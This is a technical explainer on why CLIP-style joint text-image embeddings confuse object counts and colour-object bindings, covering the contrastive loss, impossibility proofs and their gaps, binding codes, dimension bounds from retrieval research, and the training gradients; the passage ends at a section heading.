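# Why CLIP-style text-image embeddings blur counts and colours

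## How a joint text-image embedding scores a match

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that rates how well a piece of text fits a picture. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP converts the picture into one list of numbers and the text into another, then computes a score from the two lists with a short calculation. Many later models share this design, which is usually called a joint embedding, or dual encoder. One encoder handles images and another handles text, and both map their inputs into a shared space.

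The score tracks the topic of a picture well. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on 32,000 photographs, each paired with a true caption and the same caption with one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIP gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. The score is less reliable for exact content. Radford and colleagues had already reported that CLIP was weak at counting objects, and a caption that swaps the colours of two objects often scores as high as the correct one.

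### From picture and caption to two vectors

The smaller version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used, ViT-B/32, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and passes them through a 12-layer transformer, a type of network that mixes information between all positions of its input. The text encoder, also a 12-layer transformer, splits the caption into word pieces and computes a vector, called a token state, for each one.

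CLIP then discards almost all of this. It keeps only the text vector at the marker that ends the caption and the image vector at a special position that belongs to no patch. A linear projection maps each into the shared space. The results are the pooled embeddings, which in ViT-B/32 are one vector of 512 numbers for the whole caption and another for the whole image. Anything the score reflects about three dogs on a beach, including how many there are, must fit into those 512 numbers.

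The image and text encoders never exchange information. A photo of three dogs gets the same vector whether the caption is "three dogs" or "a windy day in March". A joint scorer, a model that processes image and text together, can search the picture for whatever the caption mentions, but it has to run again for every new pairing. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is CLIP ideal?* that a dual encoder needs to process each image and each text only once, after which a simple inner product scores any pair.

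Before comparing an image with a text, CLIP divides each 512-dimensional embedding vector by its length. Both vectors then have length one, so only their directions affect the score. The match score is their dot product, calculated by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. For vectors of length one, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is called cosine similarity. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

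Real scores use only a small part of that range. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and generally found values from about 0 to 0.4. A score of 0.28 is therefore a good match, not a 28% match. Scores fall in this narrow range partly because image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space even after training, which is called the modality gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) traces the gap to the training loss itself at low temperatures, a setting explained below. CLIP still retrieves well, which *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) attributes to true pairs having higher cosines than the wrong pairs around them, even though those cosines are far from 1.

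### The contrastive loss

Training starts with a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions; for CLIP, $N$ was 32,768. Let $u_i$ be the length-one vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ that of its own caption. The contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

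The numerator of the first fraction is the score of image $i$ with its own caption. The denominator is the sum of that image's scores with all $N$ captions in the batch, including its own. The fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one, and here it gives the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption. If every caption scored the same, that probability would be 1 in 32,768 and its negative logarithm about 10.4. As the correct caption's score rises further above the others, the probability approaches 1 and its negative logarithm approaches 0.

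The second fraction makes the same comparison in the other direction, holding the caption fixed and comparing all $N$ images against it. The loss is called symmetric because it includes both directions. The factor in front averages over the two directions and the batch, and the minus sign means that a good match gives a low loss.

The loss compares each image only with the captions in its batch, so it compares a picture of three dogs with the words "four dogs" only if another image in that batch has such a caption.

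The remaining symbol, $s$, is the logit scale, a single learned number that multiplies every cosine before the softmax. Many papers instead divide by a temperature, which is $1/s$. Without this scaling, the softmax would give good and bad matches nearly equal probabilities, because the cosines all lie within a few tenths of each other. Radford and colleagues started CLIP's temperature at 0.07, a logit scale of about 14, and capped the scale at 100. During training the scale rose to that cap, a temperature of 0.01. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) lists lower final scales, between 57 and 92, for CLIP models trained on two much smaller datasets.

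### What a gap of 0.01 does

Suppose a photograph shows three dogs, and its cosine similarity is 0.28 with the caption "three dogs" and 0.27 with "four dogs". A logit scale of 100 turns these into scores of 28 and 27. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the odds in favour of "three dogs" are $e^{28}/e^{27} = e$, or about 2.7 to 1. If these are the only two candidates, the probabilities are 73% and 27%.

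The odds between two captions are $e^{s \times \text{gap}}$, where $s$ is the logit scale and the gap is the difference between their cosines. A gap of 0.01 gives odds of only 1.15 to 1 at CLIP's initial training scale, and 1.8 to 1 at a scale of 57. The scale doesn't change the order of the captions, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. A larger scale therefore gives the top caption a higher probability without making the choice more reliable.

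If an irrelevant detail, such as a tighter crop or a different background, lowered the first cosine by 0.006 and raised the second by 0.006, the scores would be 0.274 and 0.276. "Four dogs" would then be the better match, by 1.2 to 1.

Gaps of about this size occur in practice. The code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* shows the model labelling a small picture of a snake from a list of 100 names, with 65.31% for "snake" and 12.29% for "turtle". At a softmax scale of 100, these percentages imply a difference in cosine of only about 0.017, even though people easily tell the two animals apart. The gap between the right match and the best wrong one is usually called the margin. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) blame small margins between right and wrong descriptions for predictions that shift when competing names are added.

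In one test by Ren and colleagues, CLIP sorted pictures of insects into five kinds with 81.2% accuracy when it had only the five insect names to choose from. When they added the names of 95 other things, accuracy on the same pictures fell to 57.0%. The pictures' cosines with the correct names stayed the same, but some of the new names scored a little higher.

Small changes of wording also affect search results. In *PRSM* (2025), a study of how paraphrases affect CLIP, changing a query's opening phrase left the top 100 results fairly stable, with a consistency of about 0.89. Rephrasing or combining the query's attributes lowered consistency to between 0.63 and 0.74.

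### Where people use the score

Image search is the most direct application. A search engine stores the image vectors in advance and returns those with the highest cosine to the query. This works well for topics but less well for logic. According to Kang and colleagues, for example, a search for "not a yellow coat" brings up yellow coats. Dataset builders also use the cosine to filter image-text pairs. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled 5.85 billion pairs from the web and discarded every English pair with a cosine below 0.28. The photograph of the three dogs would narrowly pass that cut-off with its correct caption and narrowly fail with the wrong one. Hessel and colleagues use CLIP to grade machine-written captions, multiplying the cosine by 2.5 to get a score, and others grade generated pictures in the same way. CLIP is also a common component of text-to-image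 generators, including Stable Diffusion. The evidence about match scores applies less directly to them, since a generator can use the text encoder's token states without computing a cosine with an image.

### Three different failures

Complaints about CLIP's counts and colours tend to run together three things that can occur separately.

In the simplest case, two captions differ by one word, such as "three" instead of "four" or "red" instead of "blue", and their text vectors lie close together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, compared the embeddings of 25 quantity words between 0 and 100 and found that neighbouring numbers were close together and distant ones further apart. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed only the colour of one object in a caption and found that the pooled text vectors before and after the change had an average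 cosine similarity of 0.943. The similarity is probably lower for short captions, because theirs were up to five sentences long and a single colour was a small part of the text.

Binding means recording which attribute belongs to which object. A caption can get the binding wrong while using the same words as the correct caption. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) gives the example of a picture with an orange square and a blue triangle, which CLIP often matches to "a blue square and an orange triangle". CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one in 50% to 56% of cases on three synthetic datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

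This is how a bag of concepts would behave, meaning a representation that records which concepts are present but not how they combine. Both captions contain orange, blue, square and triangle, so a pure bag of concepts gives them the same vector and the margin is zero. It could still in principle distinguish "three dogs" from "four dogs", because "three" and "four" are different concepts. A poor result on swapped colours is therefore not evidence that a model confuses numbers, or vice versa. Both problems can occur in captions like "three dogs and two cats", where the representation must also record which number belongs to which animal.

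The last failure is in the image vectors. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures with different numbers of circles in random positions and found that the pictures' vectors barely differed. If the same is true of photographs of dogs, better text vectors will not help much, because the image vectors contain little information about the count for them to match. Zhang and colleagues caution that their artificial pictures do not capture the variety of real ones, and plain circles may be an unusually hard case for a model that learned from web photographs.

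A little algebra shows how the two sides combine. Let $u_3$ and $u_4$ be the vectors of a picture of three dogs and a picture of four, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ those of the matching captions. The first picture gets the right caption if $u_3 \cdot v_3 - u_3 \cdot v_4$ is positive, and the second if $u_4 \cdot v_4 - u_4 \cdot v_3$ is. Add the two margins and the result is

$$(u_3 - u_4)\cdot(v_3 - v_4)$$

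The size of this sum depends on how far apart the two pictures are, how far apart the two captions are, and how closely the two differences align in direction. If any of these is close to zero, the margins cannot both be well above zero. Even when the sum is positive, one picture can still match the wrong caption. For example, margins of 0.03 and −0.01 have a positive sum, but "three dogs" scores higher for both pictures.

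A match is wrong when the wrong caption scores higher, not merely when two captions have close vectors. Three dogs and four dogs do look alike, so a search engine should list photographs of four dogs just behind those of three. Even close vectors leave room for the right caption to score higher. Two captions with a cosine of 0.943 are still 0.34 apart in straight-line distance, and a unit-length image vector pointing exactly along that difference would separate their scores by the full 0.34. "Three dogs" and "four dogs" could have a cosine of 0.99 and rank correctly every time, or a cosine of 0.90 and rank no better than chance if the captions differ in a direction in which the pictures do not.

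## What one dot product can and cannot express

CLIP may confuse two captions because training left their vectors in bad positions, or because no good positions exist. Kang and colleagues argue that none exist. They try to prove that no CLIP-like space can represent both a picture's basic content and which attributes belong to which objects. If they are right, neither more data nor longer training can stop a dual encoder from confusing a red cube and a blue ball with a blue cube and a red ball.

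The proof is about ideal encoders, which can place unit-length vectors anywhere, including in arrangements that no network would ever learn. Anything it shows to be impossible for them would therefore be impossible for every real model too.

### The impossibility proof

The proof starts from conditions that a good embedding space should meet, the first of which concerns content. Under Condition 1.1, a picture of a cube must score higher with "cube" than with "ball", and a picture of a cube and a ball must score higher with "cube" than with the name of any absent object. Under Condition 1.2, two pictures of the same object in different colours must have a higher cosine similarity with each other than either has with a picture of another object.

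Condition 2 is about binding and has three parts. A red cube and a blue cube must have different vectors (2.1). The word "red" must score higher with a red cube than with a blue one (2.2). A picture of a red cube and a blue ball must have a different vector from a picture of a blue cube and a red ball (2.3).

Kang and colleagues first work out where the picture of a cube and a ball should go. Writing $u$ for image vectors and $v$ for text vectors, they choose the unit vector $u$ that maximises similarity to the two objects present minus similarity to all the absent ones:

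$$u\cdot u_{\text{cube}}+u\cdot u_{\text{ball}}-\sum_{\text{absent } z}u\cdot u_z \;=\; u\cdot\Big(2u_{\text{cube}}+2u_{\text{ball}}-\sum_{\text{all } x}u_x\Big)$$

The sum over all objects is assumed to be roughly zero because random vectors in many dimensions spread out symmetrically. The expression is then largest when $u$ points along $u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{ball}}$, so the vector of a two-object scene is the sum of its objects' vectors, scaled to length one.

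Next comes colour. Condition 1.2 keeps a red cube near other cubes, so they write its vector as the plain cube's vector, slightly shortened, plus a small shift. Condition 2.2 requires the shift to lean towards the word "red", and they assume that it points exactly that way:

$$u_{\text{red cube}}=(1-\delta)\,u_{\text{cube}}+p\,v_{\text{red}}$$

Here $\delta$ is small and $p$ is the number that gives the result length one, which means solving $p^2+2(1-\delta)\,p\cos\theta=2\delta-\delta^2$. The only other quantity in that equation is $\theta$, the angle between the plain cube and the word "red". If balls are as close to "red" as cubes are, they have the same $\theta$ and so the same $p$. Blue has its own number $q$, again the same for both objects. Before scaling, the picture of a red cube and a blue ball is

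$$(1-\delta)(u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{ball}})+p\,v_{\text{red}}+q\,v_{\text{blue}}$$

A blue cube and a red ball give the same four terms as a red cube and a blue ball, in a different order, so the two pictures share a vector. This breaks Condition 2.3, and every caption scores the same with both pictures. Kang and colleagues give similar proofs for spatial relations and negation but leave counting out of scope.

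### Where the proof assumes too much

Condition 1.1 only requires a correct ranking. The proof replaces it with an optimisation target, but the best vector for that target is only one of many that rank correctly. Suppose all the object vectors are at right angles to each other, and the picture's vector is 0.9 times the normalised sum of cube and ball plus 0.44 times a unit vector at right angles to every object. Adding this extra direction lowers the picture's cosine with "cube" from 0.71 to 0.64 but leaves its cosine with absent objects at 0, so the ranking is still correct. The extra direction can therefore encode which colour goes with which object. If the colour-swapped scene uses the opposite direction, the cosine between the two scenes is 0.62 and Condition 2.3 holds.

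The target also has a smaller problem, because a sum of $M$ independent random unit vectors isn't negligible. Its length is about $\sqrt{M}$, or 10 for 100 objects, while the length of $2u_{\text{cube}}+2u_{\text{ball}}$ is only about 2.8. The sum is zero only when the vectors are arranged very evenly, as in the regular simplex that Kang and colleagues use in their proof about negation.

The assumption about the colour shift matters more. Condition 2.2 requires the shift for red to include a component along "red", but it allows another component that differs between a red cube and a red ball. Kang and colleagues check this by adding random noise to the shift, and report that the two scenes still have a cosine of about 1. Strictly, a cosine just below 1 satisfies Condition 2.3. Random noise is also a poor substitute for what a network could learn. If each colour-object pair had its own fixed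 extra component, shared by pictures and captions, that component would record which colour goes with which object.

In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) restates the conditions with an explicit margin and proves that unit vectors can satisfy all of them together, for scenes of up to 256 objects in a 512-dimensional space. Any proof that dual encoders cannot bind must therefore add an assumption, and how convincing the proof is depends on how natural that assumption is.

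The simplest assumption is that a caption's vector depends only on which concepts the caption mentions. "A red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" then have the same vector, so they score equally against any image, whatever the image encoder. To separate them, the text encoder has to represent which colour modifies which noun. It should still place "a blue dog and a red car" close to "a red car and a blue dog", since only the order has changed.

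An older impossibility result, in Brody's (2023) *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, rests on an even stronger requirement, that a true description has a cosine of exactly 1 with the picture and a false one exactly −1. "A cat or a dog" is true of both a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, so both pictures must point in the same direction as that caption. "A cat" would then have to point in that direction, because it is true of the cat picture, and also in the opposite direction, because it is false of the dog picture.

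The contradiction is valid if a true caption must have a cosine of exactly 1 with its image, but CLIP isn't used that way. Its matching pairs have cosines nearer 0.3 than 1, and search only requires the right caption to rank first. Brody leaves open whether the contradiction remains if a cosine slightly below 1 also counts as true.

The proof about negation has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues derive that the best vector for "not a chair" is the exact opposite of the vector for "chair". "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" then have the same cosine as "chair" and "penguin", although most pictures fit both negated captions. Adding a shared component for "not" removes the problem. If "chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of 0, each negated caption can be −0.8 times the object's vector plus 0.6 times a common "not" direction perpendicular to both objects. The two negated captions then have a cosine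 of 0.36, and "not a chair" still has a cosine of −0.8 with "chair".

### A placement that keeps colours attached

If red, blue, cube and ball are four unit vectors at right angles to each other, adding the concepts in "a red cube and a blue ball" gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does adding those in "a blue cube and a red ball". The sum is a bag of concepts, with no record of which colour is bound to which object.

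Now multiply before adding. The outer product of a colour and a shape multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, which here gives a table with a cell for each combination. With rows for red and blue and columns for cube and ball, the two scenes become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If captions use the same code, the first picture has a dot product of 2 with its own caption and 0 with the swapped one. Scaling the vectors to length one turns these into cosines of 1 and 0.

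Each scene vector is still the sum of its object vectors, as the first lemma requires, so adding objects together does not by itself lose track of which colour belongs to which shape. That information is lost when each object's vector is itself the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The distinction matters for CLIP because *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) finds object-level components in CLIP's scene vectors and also trains dual encoders that do bind concepts.

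The outer product alone fails Condition 1.2. A red cube and a blue cube occupy different cells, so they are no more alike than a red cube and a blue ball. The repair is to give each object a shape component as well, with the same weight as its cell in the table. A third shape, a cone, provides something that can be absent, so the code needs three shape entries and six cells. The caption "cube" uses the cube entry alone, and "red" spreads evenly over the three red cells. All the conditions used in the proof then hold:

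| Condition | Comparison | Cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, one object | Red cube with "cube", against "ball" | 0.71 > 0 |
| 1.1, two objects | Red cube and blue ball with "cube", against "cone" | 0.50 > 0 |
| 1.2 | Red cube with blue cube, against a ball of either colour | 0.50 > 0 |
| 2.1 | Red cube with blue cube | 0.50 < 1 |
| 2.2 | "Red" with red cube, against blue cube | 0.41 > 0 |
| 2.3 | Red cube and blue ball with blue cube and red ball | 0.50 < 1 |

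(Condition 1.2 also has a clause about an object's location, which the example does not model.)

The correct caption scores 1 and the swapped one 0.5. Kang and colleagues want colour to be only a small change to an object. Raising the weight of the shape component to 0.95 achieves that and shrinks the margin to about 0.10. At CLIP's logit scale of 100, this margin still gives odds of about 17,000 to 1 for the correct caption.

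### The price in dimensions

With $c$ colours and $m$ shapes, a code that includes the full table needs $cm$ cells and $m$ shape entries. Ten colours and a thousand kinds of object would therefore take 11,000 numbers, but the embeddings in CLIP's smaller model have only 512.

Codes smaller than the full outer product have existed for decades. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the usual method, which projects the outer product of two $n$-number vectors down to $n$ numbers and accepts an approximate record. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) shows that every binding operation compatible with adding vectors is a linear function of the tensor product, the general form of the outer product. Compressed codes of this kind are all projections of the tensor product.

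Lo analyses one way of encoding colour-object pairs in detail. Each colour and each object gets a random list of +1s and −1s, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives the code for the pair. The codes for different pairs are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.04 at 512 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of colours and objects.

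Crowded scenes have smaller margins. Swapping two colours in a scene of $k$ objects lowers the cosine by about $2/k$. In simulations with 4,096 dimensions, Lo measured average margins of 0.9995 for two objects, 0.4999 for four and 0.2493 for eight. The plain code almost never ranks all the objects in a scene above all the absent ones, a defect similar to the outer product's. Adding an object component fixes this too.

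A single vector can represent a long list of objects more easily than nested phrases. Lo also studies codes that combine phrases in pairs to form larger phrases, rescaling at each step. Each further level halves the margin for a swap deep inside the structure. At 512 dimensions, the margin falls below Lo's noise threshold after two levels. This limit applies to codes built this way, since an unrestricted encoder could memorise any finite set of captions. "A red cube and a blue ball" needs only one level of combination.

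Lo found that the text encoders of 18 models separate a caption from its swapped version much less than geometry allows. The test used 675 combinations of two objects and two colours, and compared both captions with a neutral list of the same words. If both captions must stay close to the neutral list, as paraphrases should, they can be only so far apart, and that distance caps the margin. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the cap averaged 0.94, while the captions were 0.24 apart. All 18 models used between 25% and 35% of the available distance. The two captions differ from the neutral list mostly in the same way, and only a little from each other.

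### Ten numbers on a circle

Two dimensions are enough to rank counts exactly. If the numbers one to ten lie on a circle at steps of 10 degrees, and each picture has the same direction as its correct caption, such as "three" for a picture of three dogs, then every picture has a cosine of 1 with the right number and a lower cosine with every other. Closer numbers also score higher, so "four" comes just behind "three" for the picture of three dogs, and "ten" is at right angles to "one".

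The weakness is the small margin between neighbouring numbers. Their cosine similarity is 0.985, so the right number scores only about 0.015 higher than its neighbour. At a logit scale of 100, that gives odds of 4.6 to 1 for the right number. If the image encoder places a picture more than 5 degrees off, a wrong number scores higher.

Real captions also describe the objects being counted. If the number accounts for a quarter of the squared length of a caption's embedding and the dogs for the rest, the gap between "three dogs" and "four dogs" drops to 0.004 and the odds drop to 1.5 to 1. A hundred numbers spaced one degree apart would still rank perfectly, but the gap would be 0.00015, which any real encoder would blur.

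Wider spacing also has drawbacks. Spreading the ten numbers around the whole circle raises the gap to 0.19, but makes "ten" a neighbour of "one". Giving each number its own dimension raises the gap to 1, but then "four" is no closer to "three" than to "ten". That might not matter for contrastive training, but an image search for "four" would no longer rank pictures of three objects above pictures of ten.

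The circle does not bind numbers to objects. Representing a caption such as "three dogs and two cats" still requires a product of number and animal, just as binding colours to shapes requires a product of colour and shape. The geometry also shows only that an embedding has room for the count, and assumes that the image encoder has already counted the dogs.

### Keeping every patch and every word

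Kang and colleagues take their proof to mean that retraining CLIP cannot fix the problem, so they change the score. Their dense cosine similarity maps use the vectors that CLIP normally discards. For each picture and caption, they compute the cosine between each of 30 text positions and each of 197 image positions (196 patches and one special position). A small convolutional network, which detects local patterns, turns this grid of 5,910 numbers into one score. Words like "above" and "left of" have no visible counterpart, so Kang and colleagues replace their rows in the grid with fixed random patterns that the network can learn to recognise.

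The network was trained on about 20,000 examples, each with a hard negative caption, while CLIP's encoders stayed frozen. The version trained on photographs raised accuracy from 20.2% to 39.9% on CLEVR-bind, a colour-binding test with simple rendered shapes (chance is 25%). On a test made from the Natural Colors Dataset, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 95.7% (chance is 50%). On a third test, which swaps attributes in captions of real photographs, it rose from 61.8% to 68.1%. NegCLIP, an ordinary dual encoder fine-tuned on hard negatives, reached 72.4% on that third test.

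These gains do not show that the geometry was at fault, because Kang and colleagues changed the score and also trained on swapped captions, which CLIP's original training rarely contained. In controls using the same data, fine-tuned CLIP scored 25.5% on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%, and a small network that read only the two pooled embeddings scored 25.4%. The network that read the maps scored 62.6%. But these controls cover spatial tests and not colours, and the fine-tuning appears to have updated only CLIP's final projection layers. The result also depended heavily on the choice of network, since a small transformer reading the same maps scored only 29.4%.

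The method also has drawbacks. Accuracy at naming flowers fell from 67.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on Caltech101, a broader set of everyday categories, fell only from 82.6% to 79.2%. A search engine using the method would have to store almost 200 vectors per picture instead of one, and run the network again for every picture-caption pair.

### How many dimensions search needs

Text search engines often use the same kind of score, with one vector for the query and one for each document. Researchers in that field have asked more generally what a dot product can express. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a collection of $n$ documents in which any group of $k$ might be the right answer to some query. Every relevant document must beat every irrelevant one by at least $2\gamma$ in cosine. They prove that the number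 of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible groups. The proof is a packing argument. Queries with different answers need vectors at least $2\gamma$ apart, and a sphere in $d$ dimensions has room for only so many. With a million documents and a required gap of 0.2, the bound is 12 dimensions for groups of two, 425 for groups of 100 and 3,296 for groups of 1,000.

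Many dimensions are needed because the margin has to be large enough to use. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, recall an older theorem that $2k+1$ dimensions are enough to pick out any group of $k$ documents from any number of documents if the margin may be arbitrarily small. The ten numbers on a circle are a simple case of this. For groups of two from 1,000 documents, the known construction guarantees a margin of only about $4\times10^{-14}$, too small to survive rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic.

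Bangachev and colleagues then calculate how many dimensions a good margin needs. When any group of $k$ documents may be the answer, the best possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, however many dimensions are available. Coming close to that margin requires a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the total number of documents, and that many is also enough. For small groups, going from a million documents to a billion raises the requirement by only about half, so their answer to the question in their title is mostly no.

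Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without an encoder, and extrapolated that 512 dimensions could handle every pair of documents from a collection of about 500,000. They used a softmax contrastive loss, as CLIP does. Bangachev and colleagues solved the same kind of task in far fewer dimensions with a sigmoid loss, which scores each query-document pair separately, so part of the apparent limit came from the optimisation.

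### One vector or several

Some search engines keep a vector for each word, which is close to what the dense maps do for CLIP. They score a document by finding its best match for each query vector and averaging the scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can be exponentially more compact than using one vector.

The hard queries combine "and" with "or", such as a request for a jacket that is red or blue, and wool or cotton, and so on through $m$ requirements. A multi-vector representation gives each requirement its own vector. Taking the best match for each requirement handles the "or", because one suitable attribute is enough, and averaging across requirements handles the "and", because a single unmet requirement lowers the total. The number of entries in this representation grows as $m^6$, while a single vector needs exponentially many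 dimensions in $m$ to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one.

Jayaram had earlier shown an exponential gap for reproducing the numerical scores of such systems. Agarwal and colleagues show that a single vector of modest size can still rank the documents in Jayaram's example correctly, so that gap did not settle the question for search.

The new theorem describes growth, and even its example with two requirements gives each document about 770 million yes-or-no attributes. For a more realistic test, Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark of 50,000 invented products. Models with several vectors did two to ten times as well as single-vector models before fine-tuning, and about twice as well after it. The gap remained in Jina Embeddings v4, which produces both kinds of representation from one network, so a difference in training data cannot explain it.

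### When the geometry is easy and learning is hard

A good arrangement of vectors helps only if an encoder learns to produce it. Weller and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested models on LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short profiles that list what people like. Each query is as simple as "who likes apples?" and has two right answers. The best single-vector models struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their top 100. In a version with only 46 profiles, directly optimised vectors solved the task in 12 dimensions, while real models with up to 4,096 dimensions failed to find every answer within their top 20.

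In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap on 20 text datasets. They froze the document vectors and computed a vector for each query that ranked the right documents as high as possible. These vectors found at least 95% of the right documents on nearly every dataset, while trained query encoders rarely found more than half and often found less than a quarter. The computed vectors relied on knowing the right answers, so they show what the geometry permits, which an encoder may not be able to reach. Fine-tuning mostly taught the encoders to handle the queries they were trained on. One large model learned its LIMIT training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right profiles for new queries, while a multi-vector model found 99.8%.

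They also prove that the difficulty can be fundamental. In a task they construct, a small network with one hidden layer could encode every query perfectly. But each part of the answer depends on whether a hidden pair of keywords contains an odd or even number of matches, so changing a single word can change the answer completely. Any learner that sees only averages over its training data needs exponentially many of those averages to beat guessing. Under certain conditions on precision and batch size, this limit also applies to ordinary gradient-based training.

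### From documents to pictures

The theorems about dimensions also apply to pictures, because they hold for any vectors compared by dot product. They require few dimensions for the tests CLIP fails. Ten colours and 100 kinds of object make 445,500 scenes with two different objects in two different colours. If each picture has one right caption, which must score 0.2 higher than the others, the bound by Weller and colleagues is only 6 dimensions. This is a minimum, so 6 may not be enough, but Lo's codes show that the number needed grows slowly. The exponential gap is even less relevant here, because "a red cube and a blue ball" has two requirements and no alternatives. It could matter for a photo search with many optional conditions.

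The evidence on learning applies less directly to CLIP, because Wikum and colleagues tested only text and nobody has shown that binding colours is as hard to learn as their constructed task. CLIP does have a comparable gap between the information in its vectors and the information reflected in its match score. Koishigarina and colleagues found that linear classifiers can read colour-object pairings from CLIP's frozen image vectors, even though its match score barely distinguishes the right caption from one with the pairings swapped.

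## What contrastive training rewards, and why exact matching costs more

An embedding with room for counts and colour pairings will encode them only if the encoders learn to do so during training. Training adjusts the encoders to lower the contrastive loss, so what they learn about the number of dogs depends on how much the loss falls when the embedding of "four dogs" moves slightly further from that of a picture of three dogs.

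### The push on one wrong caption

Take the half of the loss that compares image $i$ with every caption in the batch. Let $c_j$ be the image's cosine with caption $j$, and $p_j$ the softmax probability that the model gives that caption. The image contributes $-\log p_i$ to the loss, which expands to

$$L_i=-s\,c_i+\log\sum_k e^{\,s\,c_k}$$

Only one term of the sum contains the cosine of a given wrong caption $j$, so the slope for that caption is

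$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial c_j}=\frac{s\,e^{\,s\,c_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,s\,c_k}}=s\,p_j$$

The right caption also appears in the first term, which makes its slope $-s(1-p_i)$. Each training step therefore pushes a wrong caption away in proportion to the probability the model gives it, and pulls the right caption closer with the combined force of those pushes. Wang and Liu (2020) derived the same result for models trained on images alone in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*.

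A hypothetical batch shows how unevenly training pushes wrong captions away from a picture. The logit scale is 100, and a picture of three dogs has a cosine of 0.28 with its own caption, 0.22 with each of 20 other captions about dogs, and 0.10 with each of the remaining 32,747. The right caption gets a probability of 95%. The 20 dog captions share nearly all of the other 5%, about a hundred times as much as the 32,747 unrelated captions combined. If "four dogs", with a cosine of 0.27, replaces one unrelated caption, it gets 26%, about seven times as much as the 20 dog captions combined.

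Without "four dogs", this batch barely rewards counting. If one of the 20 dog captions reads "two dogs asleep on a sofa", using "two" to lower its score would help slightly, but the encoders can use "asleep" or "sofa" instead. The number is necessary only when a competing caption differs in nothing else.

Even then, the effect on the image vector is smaller than the 26% suggests. Its gradient is

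$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial u_i}=-s\sum_{j\neq i}p_j\,(v_i-v_j)$$

which *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) writes as the right caption's vector minus a weighted average of the wrong ones. If "three dogs" and "four dogs" have a cosine of 0.99, the difference between their vectors is only 0.14 long, a tenth of the difference between two vectors at right angles. The two captions also pass through the same text encoder, with nearly the same words. Weight changes that raise one score and lower the other mostly cancel, except where the encoder already treats "three" and "four" differently.

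A higher logit scale concentrates the push on the captions nearest the picture, even if they describe it correctly. "A trio of dogs", taken from another photograph, is a correct description of the picture, but the loss treats it as wrong and pushes it away as hard as "four dogs" at the same cosine similarity. Wang and Liu describe a similar dilemma for image models, where strong pressure on near neighbours makes pictures easier to tell apart but also separates pictures that belong together.

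### How often a near twin turns up

Suppose, for illustration, that one caption in ten million is nearly identical to a given image's caption but has a different number. A batch of 32,768 would then contain such a caption about once in 300 batches. Each image appears in only one batch per pass through the data, so it would share a batch with such a caption about once in 300 passes. Over thirty passes, the chance of this happening would be roughly one in ten.

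If every image has twins at this rate, about 107 of the 32,768 images in each batch will have a twin in the same batch. With the probabilities from the invented batch, those twins account for just under 2% of the total push on wrong captions.

Larger batches would barely raise that share, because they add ordinary competitors as well as twins. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that, in training on a single kind of input, the gradient approaches a fixed limit as the batch grows. In this example the twins' share would level off at just over 2%.

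The real rate is probably much higher for product listings, where "set of 3 bowls" and "set of 4 bowls" are common, than for holiday photographs. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) also describes hard negatives as rare in training batches, which is why some methods add deliberately false captions to the loss.

### A billion comparisons in each batch

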